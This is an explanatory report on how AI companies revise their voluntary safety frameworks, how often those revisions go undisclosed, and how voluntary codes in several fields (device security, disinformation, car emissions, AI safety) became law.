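Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also gave a more commercial reason, that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

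Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes the best case that Anthropic was learning. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to slow down. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. A flaw like that is hard to discover without trying to follow the policy. He also argues that revising early, on principle, sends a better signal than waiting until the commitment is about to bind.

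In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but that protection against theft by the strongest state-backed hackers is now only an industry recommendation. They point out that the commitment to pause was never unconditional. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this to cover a competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was binding, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

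In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public Roadmap of safety goals. The goals aren't hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Williams and Freund value both documents for their transparency, but note that Anthropic still decides what to redact and that outside review applies only in narrow circumstances.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders went further and decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. This is probably the most damaging interpretation, because it also discredits unchanged commitments and companies that haven't revised anything.

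Anthropic's next actions don't fit neatly with any of these interpretations. In April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, nine months after dropping the commitment, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but described voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time. Someone who had read only the revised policy would have expected less caution. Still, a voluntary pause that isn't written into the policy can end without a revision, so outsiders would have no broken commitment to point to.

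### How much change companies disclose

Readers can judge a revision only if they know what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often companies' own explanations identify the changes. Zhu collected 43 framework files, the available public versions from the twelve companies that had published a safety framework, along with every changelog, redline and announcement. Seven of the companies had issued at least two labeled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

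Here, a commitment is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, for example, but moving a chapter isn't. About 480 of the 710 commitments had changed materially, including 173 that were new.

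Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, without comparing the two texts. Three changes illustrate the possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's earlier framework said it would not release a model with a "high" risk rating. The new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk, and its changelog says so.
- **Partly announced.** Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its description of how much a model would have to speed up AI research to cross a threshold. Its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers knew that something in them had changed but not that this one had become vaguer.
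- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

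lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes partly announced ones, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes companies did not mention, is 30% (118 of 392).

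| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
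| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

The headline rates leave out xAI, which published no explanation of its four revisions. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The rates also leave out revisions for which Anthropic published a redline. Zhu counts those revisions as fully disclosed.

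Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. For example, it never mentioned that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across all eight accounts, longer ones left only slightly fewer changes unidentified, while those with more separate items tended to do better. Eight accounts are too few to be sure of either pattern.

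Companies can also change a text without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. Readers could have had different copies of that version without knowing it.

#### Which way the commitments moved

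Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This share doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became overall. It leaves out the 173 new commitments, and if those count as strengthening, it falls to 48%. Zhu also counted changes that moved in both directions as weakening, and gave every commitment equal weight.

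Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The pattern held in all but one of the eight revisions that came with an account, the exception being Anthropic's first. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, and the difference could easily be chance. So companies mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear that the commitment had become weaker.

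Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything. The people who write changelogs may be proud of the new measures and so describe them more fully. Either way, an organization that relies on the company's account will tend to think the framework is stronger than it is.

Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to lower their own commitments. Zhu's data show no clear pattern of this. Four other companies revised their frameworks between April and July 2026. Most changes to existing commitments at xAI and Naver weakened them, while most at Google DeepMind and slightly more than half at Meta strengthened them. The counts can't show whether any of the four was reacting to Anthropic.

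#### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and then repeated the coding three times. New copies of that model recoded 249 disputed commitments without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. These checks show that language models apply the rules fairly consistently, but not that human readers would agree. Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, while hoping to test a particular hypothesis.

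Using Claude is also awkward because Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes behind the headline rates. Zhu discloses the models used and has released the coding, so anyone can repeat it with human readers.

The models' ratings agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed less well on whether the company had announced it, and on the sample of fifty their agreement with Zhu fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate. On the cases where this question arose, the strict rate was 52% and 55% using the two other models' ratings and 58% using Zhu's.

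The lenient rate fell from 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed commitments to 30% at the end of the research, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. If each whole section counts as one unit, and one announced change is enough to count the section as announced, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate 20%. It is reasonable to conclude that companies' accounts leave out or blur about half to two thirds of the changes. The exact percentages are less certain, and no similar study of other industries' standards exists to show whether this is unusual.

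### What California and the EU require

Two sets of rules already cover revisions of these frameworks. According to Zhu, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material modification". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to review their frameworks at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the text, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

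Zhu considers a justification and a changelog insufficient because a company can provide both without identifying each change. A justification explains why a company revised its framework, as Anthropic did at length for version 3.0. A changelog describes how the framework changed, but it can cover a whole class of commitments in one line. Companies described about a third of the changes in the study this way.

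Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but the February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which gives a reason but doesn't mention that the discussions could now be half as frequent. The obligation is probably the EU code's twelve-month minimum. If so, a rule meant to keep frameworks current gave Microsoft a reason to review its own less often.

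The rates of silence didn't fall after California's law took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterward. Eight revisions are far too few to judge the law, and the companies mostly differed between the two periods.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Anthropic had described its two main edits as clarifications that didn't significantly change the policy. The redline marked all five changes, but the company's written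 summaries omitted or only partly disclosed two of them.

A redline marks every edit, including commas, without showing which ones matter. A busy reader would get more from a list showing whether each change strengthens, weakens or only clarifies the guidance, although the company would decide which changes to include and might describe a weakening as a clarification. Publishing both would make misuse hard, because anyone could check the list against the redline. It would also take the company little work, since it already knows what it changed.

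The old texts need to stay available too. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, with an itemized changelog covering four versions. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changes Anthropic lists.

These rules don't cover government guidance, but the same duty would help organizations that follow it. Australia's crosswalk, for example, didn't show the retailer which requirements had become weaker or stronger. An organization can compare two government texts itself, but hundreds of organizations would then be repeating work that the issuer could do once.

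### Attention and fatigue

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Most of the later changes were small, so a compliance manager who follows several such policies could reasonably stop checking each revision. They might then miss an important change, even one that was listed.

Research on health guidance offers some evidence of how revisions affect the people who follow it, though it measures confusion and trust better than adherence. In a Cochrane systematic review, Houghton, Meskell and colleagues (2020) analyzed 20 studies of why health workers do or don't follow infection-control guidelines for diseases such as SARS, H1N1 flu and tuberculosis. Workers reported feeling overwhelmed when local guidelines kept changing, and unsure what to do when guidelines were long, ambiguous or inconsistent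 with national ones. The studies examined workers' views and experiences, so they can't show whether frequent changes reduced adherence, or by how much.

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of changing advice in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*. In their first experiment, 300 people in Canada and the United States read a description of public health guidance that stressed either its inconsistency or its consistency. Those who read about inconsistency thought less of scientists and health authorities. The Canadians among them were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but the Americans weren't.

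In a second experiment with about 1,400 people, stressing inconsistency again lowered their opinion of the authorities and their intention to protect themselves. A short warning beforehand that guidance might change removed the effect. This is better evidence than the health workers' accounts because the researchers controlled what people read. But they measured opinions and intentions rather than behavior, and they varied how noticeable the changes were rather than how often they happened. So neither study shows that frequent revision reduces adherence.

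The results apply only loosely to AI guidance. Members of the public decide for themselves whether to wear a mask, while a company may have a budget, a manual and an employee whose job is to track changes. Following an infection-control rule is also simpler than running a program to manage AI risk. The most plausible common effect is on trust, since an organization has little reason to study the next version closely if the last one made the issuer look careless.

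Warnings may not work as well in a policy document as they did in the experiment. NIST calls its risk framework a living document, and the introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes that policy the same way. Anthropic had written exceptions into the earlier versions, but many people still took the pause as a promise that would hold. A general warning is easy to forget beside a striking promise, so an issuer would probably do better to mark the particular requirements it expects to change.

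Some of Anthropic's newer documents make changes easier to follow. Its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on what changed in the policy since the previous report, which helps readers who haven't read every version. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target dates of former goals. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that was at least as good as the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic records that it completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can quickly see why the goal was removed.

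## When voluntary codes became law

An organization deciding how much to spend on following voluntary guidance also has to guess whether the guidance will become compulsory. In three older cases, voluntary codes took between four and eleven years to become law, and two of the three laws adopted only the provisions an outsider could check. California turned voluntary AI safety frameworks into a legal requirement in sixteen months. Signatories can also drop commitments when a code is about to gain legal force. Shortly before the EU attached its disinformation code to a law, the large online platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had signed up to.

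### How a code hardens

A voluntary code becomes law most directly when a statute copies it, usually in part. A regulator can instead endorse a code, so that following it counts as evidence of complying with an existing law. The code stays optional, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show that its own methods work as well.

A public buyer can write a code into its contracts, which binds only the suppliers who want the work. American defense contracts do this with a NIST security standard, SP 800-171. Australia's general AI guidance is voluntary, but White & Case notes that the government's AI plan for its own agencies requires contractors to disclose where they use AI and accept responsibility for it. A supplier that changes its standard terms for one large buyer may find it simpler to offer the same terms to everyone.

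The remaining route is through consumer protection. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, including a promise to follow a voluntary code. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former voluntary programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States.

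The FTC has told AI companies that the same rule applies to them. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's warning that companies selling access to models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". The agency pointed to its cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp, which had allegedly disclosed people's data for advertising after promising to keep it confidential. The FTC's January 2025 list of its AI work also includes orders that required companies to substantiate claims about AI safety and bias (FTC, 2025).

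It is less clear how far this applies to promises about frontier safety. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI that, according to the law firm Reed Smith, describes deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Someone who gave a therapy app their medical history plainly relied on its promise of confidentiality. It would be harder to show that a reasonable consumer chose a chatbot because its developer had promised to protect the model's weights from theft.

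Liability also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company says only that it "may" notify the police, it breaks no promise by not doing so. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. This is sensible advice for any one company, but if most companies follow it, there will be fewer specific promises to enforce.

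#### When a code keeps a law away

A voluntary code can also prevent a law, as American utilities and German industry hoped when they made their climate promises. A government that accepts a code instead of a law can announce it without holding a vote.

Nobody knows how often voluntary codes prevent laws, because we can't observe the laws that would otherwise have passed. Delays are easier to observe. European carmakers used a voluntary agreement to hold off regulation of their cars' carbon dioxide emissions for about a decade before regulation came into force.

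### Smart devices in the UK

In October 2016 attackers used a program called Mirai to take over large numbers of internet-connected household devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. They then used the devices to knock websites offline. The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) began a review of device security soon afterwards. On 14 October 2018 it published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for manufacturers.

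The government had said that it preferred self-regulation. Less than seven months after the code came out, however, DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things* (2019), issued on 1 May 2019, proposed making parts of it compulsory because many products still had significant shortcomings. A manufacturer that started redesigning a doorbell camera in October 2018, when the code was published, could hardly have had it in the shops by then. The code probably served more as an early draft of the law than as a real trial of voluntary compliance.

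DCMS chose only three requirements for the law:

- each device has a unique password, and can't be reset to a universal factory one
- the manufacturer provides a public contact for people who find security flaws
- the manufacturer states the minimum period for which the product will get security updates

DCMS thought that making all 13 guidelines compulsory would burden manufacturers, especially small ones. The three it chose were also easy to test, because "products either meet these requirements or they do not". The third, which requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates, is weaker than it looks, since a manufacturer that states a very short period still complies.

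Several respondents to the consultation wanted the regulations to include more of the code. DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) quotes one who feared "a race to the bottom" in which companies would pursue only the three compulsory requirements. The department replied that it would add more requirements in stages, but the rules that took effect four years later still covered only three.

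Warman (2020), the junior minister responsible, told Parliament in *A Call for Views on Proposals for Regulating Consumer Smart Product Security* that poor security practices were still common. The resulting act became law in December 2022, and its requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to the law firm Cooley.

#### What manufacturers did

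The data on one of the three requirements are unusually good. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the eighth yearly survey of whether manufacturers of popular devices give security researchers a way to report flaws. The survey can check whether a policy is online, so it doesn't depend on what managers say about their own compliance.

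| Year | Manufacturers with a disclosure policy | Stage of the code or law |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code published in October |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Consultation on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Decision to legislate |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Requirements apply from April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | |

The law may not explain all of the jump of almost 12 points in 2024, because some of it may only reverse the dip of 2023, when the researchers greatly expanded their list of manufacturers. The share rose by 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022 and by 4.5 points a year between 2022 and 2025, so the law made little visible difference to the trend. The earlier rise can't all be credited to the voluntary code either, because manufacturers knew from May 2019 that a law was likely.

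The law seems to have had more effect on the content of the policies. Since 2020 the researchers have also applied a stricter test based on the UK requirements, which a manufacturer passes only if its policy includes expected response times. The share that passed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025.

The list of manufacturers changes every year, which hides some of the progress. Of the 423 manufacturers on the list in both 2024 and 2025, 24 gained a policy and five lost one, which raised the share with a policy from about 39% to 43%. Only 24% of the 68 newcomers had one.

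The survey covers manufacturers worldwide, many of which may not sell in Britain, so the 59% without a policy are not all breaking British law. A check of popular products in shops comes closer to measuring compliance. In 2025, 86% of the manufacturers sampled from UK retailers had a policy, up from 73% a year earlier. All 15 had one at three British chains (Currys, John Lewis and Argos), but only nine of 15 did at Amazon's UK site, more than a year after the requirement took effect.

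American retailers improved even more, from 45% to 78%, although the United States has no national law requiring such policies. The British law may have led manufacturers to adopt one policy for all their markets. The researchers also changed how they sampled some shops in 2025, which could explain part of the rise.

Some of the new compliance looks symbolic. Panesar and colleagues noticed that several recent adopters had put their policy in the legal section of their website, where researchers reporting flaws are less likely to look. Tefal's product manuals still gave the web address of its policy after the page had stopped loading. Meanwhile, 44 of the 48 makers of business devices had a policy, possibly because business customers ask for one.

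### The EU's disinformation code

The EU's code of practice on disinformation began in 2018 as standards that online platforms and advertisers set for themselves. The European Commission assessed the first period and in May 2021 published guidance on the code's shortcomings. The signatories then rewrote the code. The new version, which 34 organizations presented on 16 June 2022, had 44 commitments divided into 128 measures, and each signatory chose which ones to accept.

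The 2022 text was written to become part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under that law, effective 1 July. According to *The Code*, on the signatories' Code of Conduct on Disinformation website, the only changes to the text were technical amendments and small edits to the preamble.

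The platforms complied only partly with the code before it became law. *But did they really* (Mündges and Park, 2024) reached that conclusion based on the first reports under the new version, published in early 2023. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) rated Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok on eight commitments for the first half of 2024. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low, and Microsoft's were all low. The ratings measure how complete and verifiable the companies' reports were, so a low rating can result from poor reporting as well as poor practice.

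#### The withdrawals of January 2025

Endorsement under the DSA meant that independent auditors would check the largest platforms' commitments every year. In January 2025, just before endorsement, those platforms submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) adds up the measures across eleven services, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Instagram.

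| Subject | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Other advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Running and reporting on the code | 365 | 313 | −14% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
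| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Some of the cuts have a reasonable explanation. Google and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they no longer accept political advertisements, though they still have to enforce their bans. Excluding political advertising, the total still fell by 28%. More than half of the remaining measures concern running the code and reporting on it.

The EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from Europe's network of fact-checkers, describes platforms formally abandoning commitments that they had ignored for years. This fits Microsoft, whose LinkedIn and Bing had low ratings on fact-checking and dropped all their commitments on it. It fits Google badly, because Botan and Meyer had rated Google high on cooperating with fact-checkers and using their work before it withdrew Search and YouTube from every fact-checking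 measure. Giving a code legal weight may therefore lead a company to drop commitments it was keeping, perhaps because an auditor could find fault with them.

The companies' stated reasons don't settle why they cut back their commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that LinkedIn called the fact-checking measures disproportionate to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high. TikTok kept some fact-checking measures on condition that similar services did too, so another company's withdrawal could release TikTok from them.

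The American political climate changed in the same month, when Meta announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States, so the effects of the approaching audits and the politics can't be separated. But Meta cut some of the fewest commitments, and Microsoft, which had made no such announcement, cut roughly half of its own.

#### What endorsement changed

The code is still not compulsory. An EU official told Digital Journal that if Meta wanted to leave, "we cannot force them to stay", and Euronews (2025) reports that signing brings no presumption of innocence. X, which reported under the code as Twitter in 2023, is no longer a signatory. The pressure to sign comes from the DSA, because a very large platform that stays out has to show that its own measures against disinformation work at least as well as the code's.

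Evidence on practice after July 2025 is still scarce. The platforms' first reports since then appeared in March 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. The code entered the yearly audits only with the 2025–26 cycle, according to Compact, a journal on auditing and technology. In *Accountability in name only* (2026), expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries contradicted the platforms' claims to support their work. The fact-checkers are well placed to judge, but they also lose money and influence when platforms withdraw, so the audits should be a better test.

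### Carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European carmakers' association agreed with the European Commission that new cars sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, down from 186 in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009, and the Commission kept the option of proposing a law if the industry fell short.

Uptake was nearly complete because the associations covered almost every manufacturer, but the target applied to the industry as a whole. A company that made heavier cars and missed the average faced no penalty and could hope that its competitors would make up the difference. Emissions fell, partly because more buyers chose diesel, but too slowly. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target, and in 2008 the average was about 154 grams.

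The EU adopted a regulation in April 2009 that set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars and fined it for every gram above that target. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013 and below 120 in 2015. It had fallen by about 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary agreement, and it fell by nearly 5 grams a year in the seven years after 2008.

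The official figures overstate what the regulation achieved. Fuel prices, national car taxes and the recession also moved buyers toward smaller cars. The figures also come from laboratory tests, which manufacturers learned to do well in. The gap between official and on-road emissions grew from under 10% in the early 2000s to around 40% by 2015. Making the voluntary code binding therefore produced both substantive and symbolic compliance, much as it did with Britain's device manufacturers.

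The regulation kept the agreement's measure, grams per kilometer. A carmaker that had developed a more efficient engine for the voluntary target could use it to meet the compulsory one, so almost all early investment was reusable.

### From company frameworks to state law

Companies were already publishing AI safety frameworks voluntarily when California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Since January 2026, the act has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and justify material changes to it.

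California's law largely lets companies choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards, so a company that makes few commitments in its framework has little to comply with. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause, less than two months after the law took effect.

The law also changed how Anthropic arranges its documents. The company has a separate framework for its legal duties, and Zhu found that the framework's promise to publish a changelog follows California's wording almost exactly. Anthropic's broader promises remain in its voluntary policy. If other developers do the same, their legal documents could shrink to what the statute requires, while they revise everything else as they like.

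Two other states have gone further. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. In September 2026, six companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. The Illinois law had already made some version of this compulsory for the largest of them from 2028.

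In the EU, the law came first. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI followed on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it supports began to apply. The code still drew on voluntary practice, since signatories must keep a safety and security framework of the kind companies had been publishing since 2023.

Unlike the disinformation code, the AI code was written after the law and to support it, so its signatories knew the legal consequences when they signed. Signing was still voluntary, and Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The disinformation case is a reason to watch how signatories respond when regulators start to use the AI code against them.

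### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024, around the time it published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the Australian government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Nine were identical to those in the voluntary standard, so a company that followed the standard would have been nearly ready for the law. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to engage with the people affected by an organization's systems, while the tenth compulsory one would have required organizations to assess and certify their compliance with the other nine.

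The government replaced the voluntary standard in October 2025 and confirmed in its National AI Plan on 2 December that it would not impose the guardrails. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* adds that the plan rules out a standalone AI act. The government will instead rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, with help from a new AI Safety Institute.

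Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*. The likely reason is economic. According to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025), the plan focused on attracting data center investment. White & Case reports that the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had warned that compulsory guardrails would discourage innovation.

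Companies that had followed the voluntary standard because they expected a law lost the benefit of preparing early, and anything they had prepared for certification is worth much less. The "Australian Standards for AI" announced in July 2026 may change this.

### How long hardening took, and why it happened

The table shows the time from the month a voluntary text first appeared to the month the law passed or the regulator endorsed the code, and then to the month the legal effect began. It leaves out the EU's AI code because that code came after the related law.

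| Voluntary text | Law or endorsement | Years to passage | Years to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' agreement, July 1998 | EU regulation, April 2009 | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| EU disinformation code, October 2018 | Endorsement, February 2025 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| UK device security code, October 2018 | Act, December 2022 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
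| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Australia's voluntary standard, September 2024 | None | | |

The time between voluntary codes and the laws that followed them has become shorter, but the AI laws were also easier to write. California required a document that most large developers already had, while the EU had to agree on how many grams each carmaker's cars could emit.

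Three explanations are often given for why a voluntary code became law: too few organizations followed it, a scandal forced the government to act, or the text had settled enough for lawmakers to copy it. The next table compares these explanations with the cases above. It also includes Britain's salt targets because they have stayed voluntary for 20 years.

| Case | Uptake and practice before the decision | Scandal beforehand | Text | Outcome |
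|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK device security | 13% had a disclosure policy in 2019 | Mirai attack, 2016 | Little change | Law |
| EU disinformation code | Main platforms signed, partly complied | Several, including election interference | Rewritten once, then fixed | Endorsed |
| Carmakers | Nearly all joined, target missed | None | Same target throughout | Law |
| AI safety frameworks | Most large developers had one | None | Frequent revision | Law in three states |
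| Australian guardrails | A third of surveyed AI users claimed the standard | Robodebt | Replaced after 13 months | No law |
| UK salt targets | Just over half of the 2017 targets met | None | Stricter limits, same measure | No law |

Low uptake is a poor explanation for why voluntary codes became law. It fits the British devices case, but nearly every carmaker had joined the 1998 agreement, and most of the large AI developers already published frameworks. Official disappointment with the results is also a weak explanation, though the three older cases share it. A government that wants to legislate has reason to call the voluntary approach disappointing, and British officials were about as disappointed with the salt targets, which they left voluntary.

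Scandals don't explain much either. Mirai helped to produce both Britain's code and its law, but no comparable event came before the carmakers' regulation or California's act. Australia's guardrails didn't become law even though a royal commission in 2023 condemned the country's Robodebt scheme, which had used a crude automated calculation to demand welfare repayments that people didn't owe.

The cases fit better with the idea that voluntary codes become law when their text is stable. Lawmakers copied requirements that had kept the same form for years, and Australia's standard was replaced before anyone could enact it. The salt targets are an exception, since officials could have made those limits compulsory at any time. The AI frameworks seem to be another exception because companies revised them constantly, but California required companies to have a framework and left its contents to them.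 Every case except salt fits the narrower explanation that codes become law when they have a stable core that outsiders can check, but that explanation was fitted to the cases after the outcomes were known.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A government that plans to legislate has a reason to leave its voluntary code unchanged, while one that no longer wants a law is free to rewrite the code. Australia may have replaced its guardrails partly because it had already given up on making them compulsory.

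These six cases can't prove any of this, especially since four were chosen because they became law. Responsible Care and Climate Challenge, which did not become law, also had weak results. A fair test would list every voluntary code that governments or industries issued in some period, such as the 2010s, and record each one's uptake, scandals and revisions before checking which became law. Nobody seems to have done this for AI guidance or any other field.

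## Laws and contracts that name a version

Lawmakers and public buyers often cite voluntary guidance in laws and contracts instead of copying it. If the reference follows the latest version, each revision also changes what the law or contract requires. If it names a specific version, the requirements stay the same until someone updates the reference.

The US Defense Department's contracts used to require the latest version of a NIST security standard, but the department tied them to the existing version twelve days before NIST published a new one. This protected what contractors had already spent, and it has kept them on a withdrawn text for about two and a half years. Texas's 2025 AI law follows the latest version of a NIST document, so NIST can change the conditions for legal protection under the law by revising that document. Colorado's AI law had a similar provision, but the state repealed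 the law before it took effect.

### Fixed and moving references

A *fixed reference* names one version, such as "Revision 2", and does not change when the issuer publishes a new one. A company knows what it has to do, and what it spends to meet that version remains useful for legal compliance until officials change the reference, which may take years.

A *moving reference* points to the latest version of a guidance document. The law stays current without anyone amending it, but the issuer of the guidance decides part of what the law requires. NIST, for example, could change companies' legal position by editing a document it still calls voluntary.

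The main legal objection to a law that adopts future versions of guidance is that a legislature shouldn't hand over its power to make law. Its members are voting for requirements that nobody has written yet. The companies affected may also get no hearing, because the issuer doesn't have to follow lawmaking procedure. American courts take this objection more seriously when the issuer is private. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down powers that the state had given to a private foundation of cotton growers.

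Federal agencies mostly avoid the problem. When an agency incorporates an outside publication into a regulation, the Office of the Federal Register approves one edition, and later editions don't apply until the agency amends the regulation.

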